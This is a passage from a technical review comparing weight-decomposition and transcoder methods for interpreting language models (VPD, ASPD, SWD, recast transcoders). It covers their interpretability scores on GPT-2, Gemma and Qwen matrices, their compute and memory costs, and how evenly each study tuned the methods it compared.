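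All of those passages came from a sample of 2,048 tokens, and many of the published excerpts are about lobsters. A unit labelled "measure/unit" responded to carapace lengths, and the species unit responded to names such as *Homarus americanus*. The labels could be right, but a sample this narrow cannot show whether the units respond to the same things in other text. The sample also provides no comparison with transcoder features or VPD subcomponents. These tests show that SWD can describe a task with fewer connections, but not that the resulting circuit is easier to read.

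## Do the results hold in larger language models?

VPD's good results have not yet carried over to larger models. Cao and colleagues decomposed one weight matrix in each of three pretrained models, and VPD's units scored near chance on intruder detection in the two larger ones, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. In GPT-2 Small, VPD tied with a transcoder once the researchers ignored weak causal importances. But this study differed from the earlier one in method as well as model size. Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed all 24 matrices of their small model together, whereas Cao and colleagues decomposed only one matrix per model and left the rest intact.

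### Three matrices

The GPT-2 matrix is the first MLP matrix in the first layer (about 1.9% of the model's parameters). The Gemma matrix is the second MLP matrix in the fourteenth layer (about 0.8%), and the Qwen matrix is the output matrix of the eighteenth attention layer (about 0.2%).

The three tests therefore differ in more than model size. The activations entering the GPT-2 matrix have passed through only one attention layer, so they still closely reflect the individual words. Units that respond to particular words should be easier to find there than halfway through a deep model, whatever the model's size.

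All the methods used 2 billion training tokens and a target of 32 active units per token. They had 24,576 units for GPT-2 and 36,864 for each of the larger models.

Cao and colleagues compared four methods. One is VPD with its usual losses, which judge a decomposition by the model's final predictions. Another is VPD with an added local loss, which measures the error at the output of the matrix itself:

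$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{local}} = \mathbb{E}\,\Big\| Wx - \sum_c g_c\, U_c V_c^{\top} x \Big\|^2.$$

The other two are a transcoder rewritten as a parameter decomposition and a new method called ASPD.

### A transcoder rewritten as a parameter decomposition

Leaving out the biases, a transcoder computes $W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x)$. Let $V_c$ be the encoder vector of feature $c$ and $U_c$ its decoder vector. Then

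$$\text{TC}(x) = \sum_c \text{ReLU}(V_c^{\top}x)\,U_c = \sum_c g_c(x)\,U_c V_c^{\top} x,$$

where $g_c(x)$ is 1 if $V_c^{\top}x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose two features read 3 and −2 from a token. The ReLU keeps the 3 and removes the −2, so the output is $3U_1$. Switching the matrix $U_1V_1^{\top}$ on and the matrix $U_2V_2^{\top}$ off gives the same result. Each feature is thus a rank-one matrix with an on/off gate, and its encoder vector determines both whether the gate is open and how strongly the feature writes. The version in the study uses BatchTopK, so the gate opens only for the largest activations in a batch.

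Despite this algebra, the transcoder's rank-one matrices need not add up to $W$ or be removable in any combination, which are other properties that VPD aims for. The transcoder also imitates a single matrix, so its scores can't be compared directly with those of the transcoders that replaced whole MLPs in the 67-million-parameter model.

### ASPD and the line between the two families

Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD) ties each component of a weight matrix to one activation feature. Cao and colleagues wanted each component to depend on only a few features or to affect only a few. Measuring this directly would require testing every pair of a feature and a component at every training step, which is about 1.4 billion pairs with 36,864 of each.

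ASPD avoids this by pairing them from the start. A sparse autoencoder reads the residual stream vector $r$, and component $c$ is on exactly when the autoencoder's latent $a_c$ is active:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_c \mathbb{1}[a_c(r) > 0]\; U_c V_c^{\top} x.$$

Training jointly minimizes the error of $\hat{y}$ in reconstructing the matrix's output and the error of the autoencoder in reconstructing $r$. Unlike the recast transcoder, ASPD uses separate vectors to determine when a component is on and to read from the matrix's input.

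For an MLP matrix, the autoencoder reads the residual stream just before the MLP. For an attention output matrix, it reads the stream just after attention has written to it, because the earlier vector lacks the information that attention brings in from other tokens. On Qwen, the gate for an attention output matrix therefore receives a vector that already includes the output its components have to reproduce.

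ASPD belongs partly to each family. Its units are rank-one matrices that operate on the original matrix's input, as in parameter decomposition. But a dictionary determines when they are used, and the loss doesn't require them to sum to $W$ or to be removable in any combination. If ASPD beats VPD, this suggests that a dictionary can be a useful gate for weight components, but it doesn't show that dictionaries beat parameter decompositions in general.

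Cao and colleagues also used ASPD to decompose all 72 matrices of GPT-2 Small together into 442,368 components. They examined an indirect-object prompt about Mary and John, for which earlier research had identified the attention heads involved. One of these heads attends from a repeated name to the word that followed its first occurrence. Two components contributed most to this attention pattern, one active on names and the other on words that follow names. Subtracting both from the model's weights removed the pattern.

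This is direct evidence about the original weights, but the components were sometimes broader than the researchers wanted. For example, they found no component specific to "Mary". They also found several similar components for words that follow names, but only a few of these mattered.

### Scores on the three models

The study used intruder detection and three further measures.

Overlap is the number of distinct tokens on which two units are both active, divided by the number on which at least one is active. If one unit is active on "dog", "cat" and "the", and another on "cat", "the" and "ran", they share two tokens out of four, so their overlap is 0.5. A high average overlap means that many units are redundant.

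For the other two measures, Cao and colleagues trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the output of each matrix. The agreement score pairs each unit with the autoencoder feature it affects most. A language model then compares texts that activate the unit with texts that activate the feature. It gives the pair 3 points if their meanings are similar, 2 if it is unsure and 1 if they differ. Subtracting the average for random pairs gives a score where 0 is chance level and 2 is the maximum.

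The editing score measures whether a chosen autoencoder feature can be changed without disturbing the others. The researchers subtracted from the weight matrix the units with the largest effect on that feature, and calculated what share of the total change in feature activations fell on it. They divided this share by the share for an equal number of random units, so a score of 1 is no better than random.

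The table gives the results with 95% confidence intervals.

| Measure and model | VPD | VPD with local loss | Recast transcoder | ASPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder detection, GPT-2 | 0.37 ± 0.03 | 0.43 ± 0.03 | 0.54 ± 0.04 | 0.68 ± 0.04 |
| Intruder detection, Gemma | 0.20 ± 0.02 | 0.25 ± 0.02 | 0.29 ± 0.03 | 0.62 ± 0.03 |
| Intruder detection, Qwen | 0.22 ± 0.02 | 0.24 ± 0.02 | 0.60 ± 0.04 | 0.57 ± 0.04 |
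| Overlap, GPT-2 | 0.01 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.01 ± 0.00 |
| Overlap, Gemma | 0.44 ± 0.01 | 0.14 ± 0.00 | 0.10 ± 0.01 | 0.03 ± 0.00 |
| Overlap, Qwen | 0.18 ± 0.00 | 0.24 ± 0.01 | 0.05 ± 0.00 | 0.03 ± 0.00 |
| Agreement, GPT-2 | 0.31 ± 0.11 | 0.45 ± 0.13 | 0.94 ± 0.15 | 1.02 ± 0.14 |
| Agreement, Gemma | −0.02 ± 0.10 | 0.07 ± 0.12 | 0.27 ± 0.17 | 0.30 ± 0.11 |
| Agreement, Qwen | 0.17 ± 0.11 | 0.10 ± 0.14 | 0.64 ± 0.15 | 0.61 ± 0.14 |
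| Editing, GPT-2 | 0.9 ± 0.2 | 0.3 ± 0.2 | 3.0 ± 0.7 | 3.1 ± 0.5 |
| Editing, Gemma | 0.5 ± 0.1 | 0.7 ± 0.2 | 4.3 ± 1.1 | 2.7 ± 0.8 |
| Editing, Qwen | 0.9 ± 0.2 | 1.1 ± 0.2 | 2.5 ± 0.4 | 6.7 ± 0.9 |

On Qwen, the recast transcoder and ASPD are about equally interpretable, while VPD is barely above the chance level of 0.20. On Gemma, VPD is exactly at chance, and its units are active on many of the same tokens. The transcoder also does poorly on the intruder test for the Gemma matrix.

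Cao and colleagues suggest that the transcoder scored low on Gemma because its gate reads activations from inside the MLP, which contain less information than the residual stream, and most of its units end up active on only a few unrelated tokens. But they expect the same problem inside an attention layer, and the transcoder did as well as ASPD on Qwen's matrix, which takes its input from inside one. Some other property of the Gemma matrix must therefore be involved.

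ASPD's intruder scores are weak evidence about its weight components. The test uses only the texts on which a unit is active, and in ASPD the autoencoder alone determines which texts those are. Replacing the vectors $U_c$ and $V_c$ with random ones would leave the score unchanged. The score of 0.62 on Gemma therefore shows that a dictionary of the residual stream is interpretable. The agreement and editing scores are better evidence about the weight components, because both depend on what a component writes.

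The editing ratios also exaggerate the difference between ASPD and the transcoder on Qwen. ASPD scores 6.7 and the transcoder 2.5, but the share of the total change that falls on the chosen feature is almost the same, at 5.3% for ASPD and 5.0% for the transcoder. ASPD's ratio is higher because editing its random units is less precise. VPD's share is 2.0%. Five percent is a lot for one feature among tens of thousands, but about 95% of the change still falls on features that the edit was not meant to change.

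Cao and colleagues leave out a basic measure, how accurately each of the four methods reproduces its matrix. They report neither reconstruction errors nor increases in cross-entropy. A VPD run that failed to converge could therefore get the same scores in this table as one that found an accurate but unreadable decomposition. They also report no repeated training runs, although VPD's units differ considerably between runs.

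### Reruns with other settings

Cao and colleagues checked several ways the comparison might have been unfair to VPD. The table shows how the changes affected intruder detection.

| Version | GPT-2 | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPD, importance above 0 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| VPD, importance above 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| VPD, importance above 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| VPD with local loss, importance above 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
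| VPD with local loss, no removal losses | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| VPD with local loss, no weight-matching loss | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Recast transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Recast transcoder with removal loss | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Recast transcoder with weight-matching loss | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.36 |

Ignoring causal importances below 0.1 raises VPD's score on GPT-2 to 0.53, about the same as the transcoder's 0.54. The same cutoff made VPD competitive with transcoders in the 67-million-parameter model. This is independent support for the claim that VPD's units can be as interpretable as a transcoder's. The cutoff barely helps on the larger models, where even the tokens where a unit is strongly important have no clear pattern. On Gemma, the average overlap between units stays at 0.46.

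Cao and colleagues conclude that VPD fails to produce interpretable components on the larger models, with or without the local loss. The results support this for the original VPD, but the version with the local loss does better than they suggest. With the cut at 0.1, it scores 0.38 on Gemma, higher than the recast transcoder, and its units overlap less (0.04 compared with 0.07). It also scores well above chance on Qwen, though far below the transcoder.

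Another check tested whether VPD did poorly because it had the wrong level of sparsity. BatchTopK sets the average number of active units, whereas VPD only penalizes active units, which often left too many or too few. The researchers therefore added a controller that strengthens the penalty when more than 32 units are active and weakens it when fewer are. All the versions with a local loss used this controller, but the main VPD run did not, to stay close to the original method. Adding it to that run changed the intruder score from 0.37 to 0.34 on GPT-2 and from 0.22 to 0.20 on Qwen. The editing score on GPT-2 fell from 0.9 to 0.2. The wrong level of sparsity therefore doesn't seem to explain the poor results.

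Changing the loss terms gave less consistent results. Training the recast transcoder to tolerate the return of inactive features brought its intruder scores close to chance on all three models and lowered its agreement with the independent autoencoder, from 0.64 to 0.12 on Qwen. However, VPD with the local loss did not recover when it was trained without the removal losses. Its intruder score rose slightly on Gemma and Qwen but fell from 0.43 to 0.28 on GPT-2, and its edits on Qwen became less precise, with the score dropping from 1.1 to 0.4.

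The transcoder was also badly suited to the removal requirement, because the same vector opens a feature's gate and sets its strength. VPD avoids this conflict by using a separate gate. Cao and colleagues still think the requirement could be valuable, since it should make units safe to edit independently and prevent feature splitting, but they are unsure whether training can find such units.

### Does a single matrix give VPD too little to learn from?

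Cao and colleagues attribute VPD's trouble in deeper models mainly to a weak learning signal. VPD learns which subcomponents matter only from changes in the model's final predictions. In the 67-million-parameter model, it masked about half of the matrices at a time on average. In Qwen, it masked a single matrix containing 0.2% of the parameters, and because that matrix was halfway through the model, later layers could dampen the effect.

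The signal can become very weak because KL divergence grows with the square of the change when changes are small. If an error in one matrix moves the predictions a tenth as far, it causes a hundredth of the loss.

Yan and colleagues found independent evidence that single matrices matter less in larger models. When they replaced a matrix with two sparse factors that together had a quarter as many nonzero entries, the cross-entropy rose by 0.0050 in Qwen2.5-0.5B, 0.0012 in the 1.5-billion-parameter version and 0.0006 in the 3-billion-parameter version. It did not rise in Qwen3.5-27B. Such a replacement would be hard to distinguish from the original matrix using a loss on the final predictions.

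Another possible explanation for these figures is that larger matrices are easier to approximate with sparse factors. Distinguishing the two explanations would require knowing both the error at each matrix's output and the change in predictions.

A small loss needn't prevent learning, because its size matters only relative to the other loss terms. Dividing the sparsity penalty by 100 shifts its balance with the prediction loss about as much as multiplying the prediction loss by 100. The sparsity controller adjusts this balance automatically, and it didn't help VPD, although it left the weight-matching term unchanged. Rescaling also wouldn't help if the final predictions contain little information about most of what the matrix writes.

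The local loss supplies that missing information, so it is a better test. Without a cut on causal importance, it raises VPD's intruder score by only 0.02 to 0.06. With the cut at 0.1, it lowers the score on GPT-2 from 0.53 to 0.41 but raises it from 0.22 to 0.38 on Gemma and from 0.26 to 0.34 on Qwen. A weak signal would produce this pattern, since the added loss should help most where the matrix has the least effect on predictions. But the pattern could also be a coincidence, since there are only three matrices and they are of different types.

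A weak signal can't be the whole explanation, because a large gap remains on Qwen even with the local loss. VPD without its removal losses learns only from the matrix's own output and weights, but it scores 0.27, compared with 0.60 for the recast transcoder. The weight-matching loss may account for part of the gap, since adding it to the transcoder lowers that score to 0.36. The two methods also differ in their gates and in how they enforce sparsity.

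Yan and colleagues found that a local loss had a clearer benefit for accuracy. With it, VPD's gated rank-one units closely reproduced a matrix even in a model with 27 billion parameters. The researchers did not run an intruder test on those units, so the result doesn't show that they are interpretable.

Decomposing many matrices together would test the weak-signal explanation most directly. If VPD's scores on the same GPT-2 matrix rose when it decomposed the other 71 as well, training on a single matrix would be at least partly responsible for its low scores. Cao and colleagues' appendix describes a VPD gate large enough for all of GPT-2, but the published whole-model results cover only ASPD.

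### Measures based on an autoencoder

The agreement and editing scores may favour the recast transcoder and ASPD because they use a sparse autoencoder to define what counts as a meaningful change. This autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the matrix's output with 32 active features per token, and the recast transcoder reconstructs the same output with the same sparsity rule and average number of features. The transcoder's output directions are therefore likely to resemble the autoencoder's, even if neither set matches the model's mechanisms.

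VPD instead aims to identify the subcomponents needed for the model's predictions. Suppose a subcomponent writes a large vector that later layers ignore. VPD can mark the subcomponent as unneeded because removing it doesn't affect the predictions. The autoencoder still registers a large change, and the editing score counts that change as a side effect.

The editing score also measures side effects only on tokens where a chosen feature is active. Subtracting a unit from the weights changes the matrix for every token, including those where the gate would have kept the unit off. VPD's random and adversarial masks are meant to make this kind of change harmless, but the score doesn't test whether they do. A fairer editing test would measure changes in the model's predictions on text that doesn't involve the chosen feature.

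On GPT-2, VPD ties with the transcoder on intruder detection at a cut of 0.1, but its edits are no better than random. Its units may activate on clearly related texts but write a mixture of unrelated things, or they may write along directions that the autoencoder divides differently. The editing score can't distinguish these explanations.

But this objection doesn't rescue VPD on the larger models. Intruder detection and overlap don't use the autoencoder, and VPD does badly on both.

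### Poor training or a limit of the method?

Cao and colleagues used the same weights for VPD's original loss terms on all three models, so better tuning might raise the scores. VPD's results on Gemma improved with the local loss and a higher cut, which suggests that they had not been as good as they could be. But a method that needs careful tuning for every matrix would be hard to use on a model with hundreds of matrices, even if it could eventually match a transcoder.

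The results could also reflect a real limit. If larger models lack weight linearity, the property that Heimersheim questioned, no amount of tuning will produce the desired decomposition. The transcoder's collapse under the removal loss is consistent with this, but it is weak evidence because the transcoder's gate was unsuitable. The study has no test to tell whether the decomposition doesn't exist or training failed to find it.

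VPD's inventors were aware of this distinction before the larger tests. In a comment on their announcement, one of them wrote that the method would struggle to separate several circuits in one layer if all of them were used on every token. The inventor said that separating circuits that are merely very common would lower the training loss, but didn't know whether training could currently find a solution that separates them.

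The same announcement, from May 2026, described parameter decomposition as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". Bushnaq and colleagues are more cautious. They acknowledge that 67 million parameters is still small and say that larger models will require better adversarial searches and better causal importance functions. The results on Gemma and Qwen support the more cautious view.

### Replies and later decompositions

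The VPD team does not seem to have published a reply to Cao and colleagues, and no full VPD decomposition of a multi-billion-parameter model seems to be available. The nearest related work is by Vigouroux and Sharkey, who applied their targeted method to a 12-layer transformer with 85 million parameters in its layers, about as many as GPT-2 Small. They decomposed its matrices together, using the same two Python prompts as in their four-layer test.

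The method found 248 subcomponents, about five per matrix. Removing the ones specific to these prompts stopped the model from completing them with "np" and "pd" but barely changed its predictions on other text. The researchers then swapped the output directions of two pairs of subcomponents, one in an attention layer and one in an MLP. The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". Training had not optimised the subcomponents for this swap, so its success is good evidence that they capture how the model produces these completions.

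A method trained with a loss on the final predictions can therefore find useful subcomponents in a 12-layer model, at least when it decomposes many matrices together and has a narrow target. Depth alone is unlikely to explain VPD's failures. But the two completions are short memorised sequences, which Vigouroux and Sharkey describe as relatively easy to edit. Their model is also about a hundredth the size of Qwen-3-8B.

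## What did each method cost to train, and how carefully was it tuned?

By a rough estimate, one VPD run on the 67-million-parameter model took about 150 times as much computation as training a large set of per-layer transcoders for the same model, and about 900 times as much as training a small set. Nobody has tuned the methods equally carefully. In each of the three main comparisons on language models, the researchers who ran it had proposed the method that came out ahead, and they made few adjustments to the rival methods' settings.

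### Training text

The table gives the number of training tokens each method processed, counting repeats, because this is the easiest measure of training to compare. For Yan and colleagues, the table covers the versions they used in their circuit tests on single matrices, including the VPD variant that learns to match the matrix's output.

| Study and model | VPD | Transcoders | Other method |
|---|---|---|---|
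| Bushnaq and colleagues, Pile model | 13.1 billion | 500 million | None |
| Cao and colleagues, each of three models | 2 billion | 2 billion | ASPD: 2 billion |
| Yan and colleagues, GPT-2 Small | 4.2 million | 2.0 million | SWD: 16,384 |
| Same study, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 16.8 million | 25.2 million | SWD: 1,024 |
| Same study, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.2 million | 25.2 to 33.6 million | SWD: 1,024 |
| Same study, Qwen2.5-3B | 16.8 million | 25.2 million | SWD: 2,048 |
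| Same study, Qwen3.5-27B | 200 million | 67 to 134 million | SWD: 2,048 |

The counts vary so widely partly because the tasks differ. The VPD run on the Pile model had to find the parts of 24 matrices and learn when each part matters, using only the model's predictions. The runs in the last five rows had to imitate a single matrix whose correct output was available for every token.

In the study by Cao and colleagues, VPD trained on the same number of tokens as the transcoder but used considerably more computation. Training the transcoder requires only the matrix's input and output, so the layers after that matrix never have to run. VPD's original loss depends on the model's final predictions, so every training step has to run those later layers and send gradients back through them several times.

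### An estimate of the compute

Vigouroux and Sharkey give rules for estimating the compute of a decomposition in floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. A forward pass, which computes a network's output, takes two operations per weight per token. A backward pass, which computes the gradients, takes twice as many. Training a network with $N$ weights therefore takes about $6N$ operations per token, plus smaller amounts for attention.

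Each VPD training step runs the original model once, to get the predictions that the masked model should match. It also runs the gate (the causal importance network) forwards and backwards. The masked model then goes forwards and backwards four times, once with random masks and three times for the adversary. With the published sizes, this gives:

| Part of a VPD training step | Billions of operations per token |
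|---|---|
| Original model, forward only | 0.14 |
| Gate, forward and backward | 3.33 |
| Masked model with random masks | 0.98 |
| Masked model with adversarial masks, three passes | 2.93 |
| Total | 7.38 |

Multiplying by 13.1 billion tokens gives about $9.7 \times 10^{19}$ operations.

If the larger transcoders have 32,768 features for each of the four MLPs, their encoder and decoder vectors contain about 201 million weights in all, so training takes 1.21 billion operations per token. Running the original layers to collect activations adds 0.06 billion. Over 500 million tokens, the total is about $6.4 \times 10^{17}$ operations, and VPD took about 150 times as many. With 4,096 features per MLP, the transcoders need about $1.1 \times 10^{17}$ operations, so VPD took about 900 times as many.

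These figures leave out the delta components and differences in hardware efficiency. They also treat every matrix as masked on every pass, although VPD masks only about half of them at a time. Correcting for these might change the ratio by a factor of two, but is very unlikely to change it by a factor of ten. Transcoders trained on the model's predictions take more compute to train than ordinary ones because the altered model has to run as well, but VPD still took roughly 120 to 320 times as much.

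VPD also decomposed attention, which the transcoders did not. This explains little of the gap in compute, because attention accounts for only about 16% of the compute used to run the subcomponents. The gate and the adversary together account for about 85% of VPD's compute. For larger models, Bushnaq and colleagues advise using a bigger gate and possibly more adversarial steps.

By the same rules, training the 67-million-parameter model took about $2.2 \times 10^{19}$ operations, so decomposing it took more than four times as much compute as training it. The ratio would be even higher for a model with a more typical training run, since this one was trained on an unusually large amount of text for its size.

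Bushnaq and colleagues trained 16 ordinary transcoder sets for their main comparison, eight per-layer and eight cross-layer. Training all 16 took about a twelfth of the compute used for the single VPD run. The study does not show whether longer training would have improved the transcoders, so a comparison at equal compute would be useful for choosing between the methods on a fixed compute budget.

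### Memory

Few of these studies report memory use, but one can estimate the minimum from the number of values that training must store. VPD trains about 121 million numbers in its subcomponents and 539 million in its gate. Adam, the usual optimiser, also keeps two running averages for each number. At four bytes per value, the numbers and their averages take up about 8 gigabytes.

The adversary needs more memory than that because it keeps a separate strength for every subcomponent at every position in a batch, which is $38{,}912 \times 64 \times 512$, or nearly 1.3 billion values. These values and Adam's two running averages for each take up about 15 gigabytes. The larger per-layer transcoders need about 2.4 gigabytes for the same kinds of storage. All these totals exclude gradients and the activations held temporarily during training.

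A single data-centre GPU can hold any of this, so memory was probably not the main obstacle at this scale. But the adversary's memory use grows with the number of subcomponents times the number of tokens in a batch, so larger models would need smaller batches or an adversary that shares strengths between positions.

Cao and colleagues used four GPUs to decompose all 72 matrices of GPT-2 Small with ASPD. That run had no adversary, and its gates were simple per-token encoders.

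### Why sparse factors need so little text

For the versions in the table, SWD used less than 1% of the text that transcoders and the modified VPD used. On Qwen3.5-27B, it needed 2,048 tokens, while the trained alternatives needed at least 67 million.

The trained methods have to learn what the matrix does from examples. SWD's solver already has the matrix. It sets one factor to the identity and the other to a pruned copy of the matrix, then improves them in turn. Text enters the calculation only through

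$$G = \mathbb{E}\left[h^{\top}h\right],$$

where $h$ is an activation vector entering the matrix. This tells the solver which input directions are common, so that it can put its errors where they do least harm. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the 1,024 tokens supply fewer activation vectors than the matrix has input dimensions (4,864), so most of the information must come from the weights.

The sparser SWD versions save fewer tokens. Yan and colleagues fitted them on the Qwen models with about a million tokens, which is 3 to 4% of the number used for the Qwen2.5 transcoders and a quarter of the number used for the modified VPD on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

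The saving in compute may be smaller than the saving in text. The solver makes 40 passes over both factors for GPT-2 and eight for the Qwen models, solving a regression problem at each update. Yan and colleagues warn that their data figures aren't matched across methods for optimisation steps or compute.

Yan and colleagues also replaced all 48 matrices of GPT-2 Small, using 20.6 million tokens for factorizing and fine-tuning. A weight-sparse model trained from scratch needed 2.9 billion tokens to reach almost the same cross-entropy. The 20.6 million tokens exclude GPT-2's original training data, so the comparison shows that adapting a trained model takes fewer tokens than training a new one. SWD's task is also easier than VPD's, because it doesn't include learning when each unit is needed.

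### Decomposing only what matters for one kind of text

A researcher who wants to understand how a model handles one topic may not need every subcomponent. The targeted method of Vigouroux and Sharkey reduces the cost of VPD by decomposing only the mechanisms that a chosen set of inputs uses. It writes each matrix as

$$W' = \sum_i m_i U_i V_i^{\top} + m_{\Delta}\Delta,$$

where each $m$ is a mask and $\Delta$ is the delta component. In full VPD, training pushes $\Delta$ towards zero. Here it may stay large, because it holds everything that the researcher has chosen not to decompose.

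Suppose the target is CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages. Training alternates between CSS and ordinary text. On CSS, the adversary may weaken or remove $\Delta$, so the subcomponents must be able to reproduce the model's predictions without it. On ordinary text, $\Delta$ stays at full strength, while the unneeded subcomponents take random strengths. The sparsity penalty counts the subcomponents needed on either kind of text, but not $\Delta$. Training therefore moves any mechanism that CSS doesn't use into $\Delta$.

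Ordinary text is necessary because the target text produces too narrow a range of activations. A subcomponent trained only on CSS could have any effect on activations that CSS never produces. Vigouroux and Sharkey showed this problem when they decomposed their 12-layer model for the two Python import prompts without any ordinary text. The subcomponents reproduced the right completions, but removing them badly damaged the model's performance on unrelated text.

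The first test of the saving used the compressed computation network, with three of its 100 inputs as the target. The method found exactly the three expected subcomponents in the input matrix. It converged in about 500 steps and worked with as few as five subcomponent slots per matrix, while a full decomposition took about 2,500 steps and needed at least 100 slots.

The CSS run decomposed the same 67-million-parameter model as Bushnaq and colleagues with about 7% of the compute of the full VPD run. Applying the CSS paper's rules for counting compute to the published settings gives the same percentage. The reduction comes from processing a quarter as many tokens and using a little over a quarter as much compute per token. The CSS gate had about 52 million parameters, a tenth as many as the gate in the VPD run, and the CSS run used 6,584 subcomponent slots instead of 38,912.

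The narrower target may not account for all of this reduction in training compute. Nobody seems to have tried the full decomposition with a gate that small or a run that short, so it may not have needed all the compute it used.

The CSS run produced 1,638 subcomponents, with about 90 in use per token. Under adversarial masks, its KL divergence from the original model was 0.45, lower than the values reported for the full decomposition. However, this score covers only CSS, whose regular syntax may make it easier to reproduce than a mixture of all kinds of text. With only the CSS subcomponents present, the model still predicted CSS fairly well but performed much worse on every other language tested. On English text, it tended to predict "the" repeatedly.

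### What the targeted method gives up

The resulting subcomponents describe only what the model computes on the target text. In the five-feature toy model with an identity matrix between its two layers, targeting feature 2 gives one subcomponent for that matrix, which copies the feature's direction. The whole matrix appears only when the target contains several features.

Redundant mechanisms are another risk. If a model has two ways to make the same prediction, the sparsity penalty favours keeping one and leaving the other inside $\Delta$. A researcher who tried to erase a fact by removing the visible mechanism could then leave the one in $\Delta$ still working.

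Vigouroux and Sharkey tested for hidden copies by removing each subcomponent from the full model and from the circuit of active subcomponents. If removal does little harm to the full model but clear harm to the circuit, something outside the circuit is probably compensating. They first tried this on a toy network they had trained to copy a number in two separate attention layers, either of which was enough. The decomposition missed many of that network's attention subcomponents. They also found preliminary signs of missing mechanisms in the CSS run, but none in the 12-layer run on the Python prompts. Full VPD could have the same problem, though its small delta component leaves less room for missing mechanisms.

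### What a user of VPD has to tune

The important settings for a BatchTopK transcoder are the number of features, the number active per token and the learning rate. VPD has more settings, and they interact.

Bushnaq and colleagues publish a training recipe that lists six settings to adjust for a new model. They say three usually need the most work: the weight on the importance penalty, the learning rate and the adversary's learning rate. Too much weight on the importance penalty makes the decomposition collapse and reconstruct badly, while too little leaves too many subcomponents active. The other three settings are the weight on the frequency penalty, the number of subcomponents and the weight on the delta term. One can raise the delta term's weight tenfold at a time until the subcomponents together reproduce the model.

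To judge whether a run has succeeded, they recommend checking the reconstruction error under a new adversary and the number of active subcomponents.

### Tuning in the VPD paper

VPD's inventors tuned it throughout the project. Dan Braun and Lucius Bushnaq adjusted its settings, and the method itself changed many times in response to results. Bushnaq had already worked on the adversarial loss with toy models and an earlier language model.

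Bart Bussmann, an experienced transcoder researcher who had previously co-invented the BatchTopK sparsity rule they used, trained the transcoders and evaluated their reconstructions. The sweep covered four levels of sparsity and two dictionary sizes, but every run used the same learning rate, batch size and amount of text. The team also ran the matched-objective test, in which VPD lost its overall lead, and they would have had little reason to add it if they had only wanted to make VPD look good.

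Each method was trained with five seeds to measure how well runs agree, but the reconstruction curves seem to come from one run per setting. Without repeated runs, it's unclear how much of a small difference on those curves is due to chance. VPD's main lead over ordinary transcoders is less likely to be due to chance alone, because it appears at many points along the curves.

### Settings carried over to larger models

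Cao and colleagues mostly followed the original VPD. The table compares their main VPD settings with those used for the Pile model.

| Setting | Pile model | Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Matrices decomposed together | 24 | 1 |
| Training tokens | 13.1 billion | 2 billion |
| Weight on the importance penalty | 0.0002 | 0.00001 for all three models |
| Initial learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
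| Adversary's learning rate | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Adversarial updates per step | 3 | 3 |
| Subcomponents for a 768 × 3,072 matrix | 3,072 | 24,576 in GPT-2 |
| Gate | 8 blocks, width 2,048 | 4 or 5 blocks, width 512 or 1,024 |

The three settings that most need tuning, according to the recipe, were therefore identical for GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B, although the models differ greatly in size and the chosen matrices have different roles. Cao and colleagues say they chose the weights to keep the losses in proportion on every model. But when they added a removal loss to the recast transcoder, they gave it a weight of 0.5 on GPT-2, 0.0011 on Gemma and 1.4 on Qwen. If balancing that loss required weights that differed more than a thousandfold, a single importance weight seems unlikely to have suited VPD on all three models.

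However, the sparsity controller, which adjusts this weight during training, didn't improve the original VPD's intruder scores, so a poorly chosen weight is less likely to explain its results. There is no similar check for either learning rate, and according to the recipe, deeper models may need more adversarial steps with a lower adversarial learning rate.

The number of subcomponents also departs from the recipe's guideline that training tends to work best with at most about twice as many as the matrix needs. GPT-2's matrix had eight times as many subcomponents as the first MLP matrix in each layer of the Pile model, although the matrices have the same shape. This may not have mattered much, since a fourfold increase did little harm in the capacity test on the Pile model.

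The gates were narrower and shallower than the recipe suggests for models of these depths, but that advice is for decomposing whole models, and a gate for one matrix has a simpler task. The shorter training run could be a bigger problem, but without reported reconstruction errors, readers can't check whether VPD had converged.

Cao and colleagues trained the recast transcoder with a Matryoshka loss, which requires small portions of the dictionary to work without the rest, and an auxiliary loss, which revives features that have stopped activating. Bushnaq and colleagues list neither for their transcoders. The study's confidence intervals describe variation between sampled units or edits, not between training runs.

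### One sparsity penalty for five models

Yan and colleagues tuned their baselines less than they varied SWD. They trained transcoders of two widths for each single-matrix comparison, but used one seed and the same sparsity penalty weight for all five models. The penalty grows with the size of feature activations, so the same weight can have a very different effect in a model with larger activations.

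Matching the cross-entropy of the replacements doesn't correct for this. Two transcoders can be equally accurate even if one uses many weakly active features and the other a few strong ones, and their circuits may differ in size. A sweep over the penalty would have shown how much smaller the transcoder circuits could become at the same accuracy.

The modified VPD was also trained with only one seed per model. Its gate was a small network with a hidden width of 128 on GPT-2 and a listed width of only 12 on Qwen3.5-27B. This design seems similar to one that Bushnaq and colleagues used in earlier versions and later replaced with a transformer. The failed run with VPD's original loss on a GPT-2 matrix used only an eighth as much training text as the Pile model, so it is hard to tell how much of the failure came from the loss itself.

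### Who wins, and how far can tuning move a ranking?

VPD outperformed ordinary transcoders in its inventors' study, and SWD led in the paper that introduced it. ASPD and the recast transcoder led in the study by Cao and colleagues, who present both as their own methods.

Researchers are more likely to publish a new method if it beats the existing ones, so this pattern would appear even if every comparison were fair. But researchers also know their own method best, notice when one of its runs has gone wrong, and keep adjusting the method until it works. They rarely give a poorly performing baseline the same attention.

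Research on sparse autoencoders shows that the choice of settings can reverse a ranking. In Bal's toy model, the autoencoder with a fixed number of active latents beat the older kind when that number was four, but with six it did worse than the older kind at its best setting.

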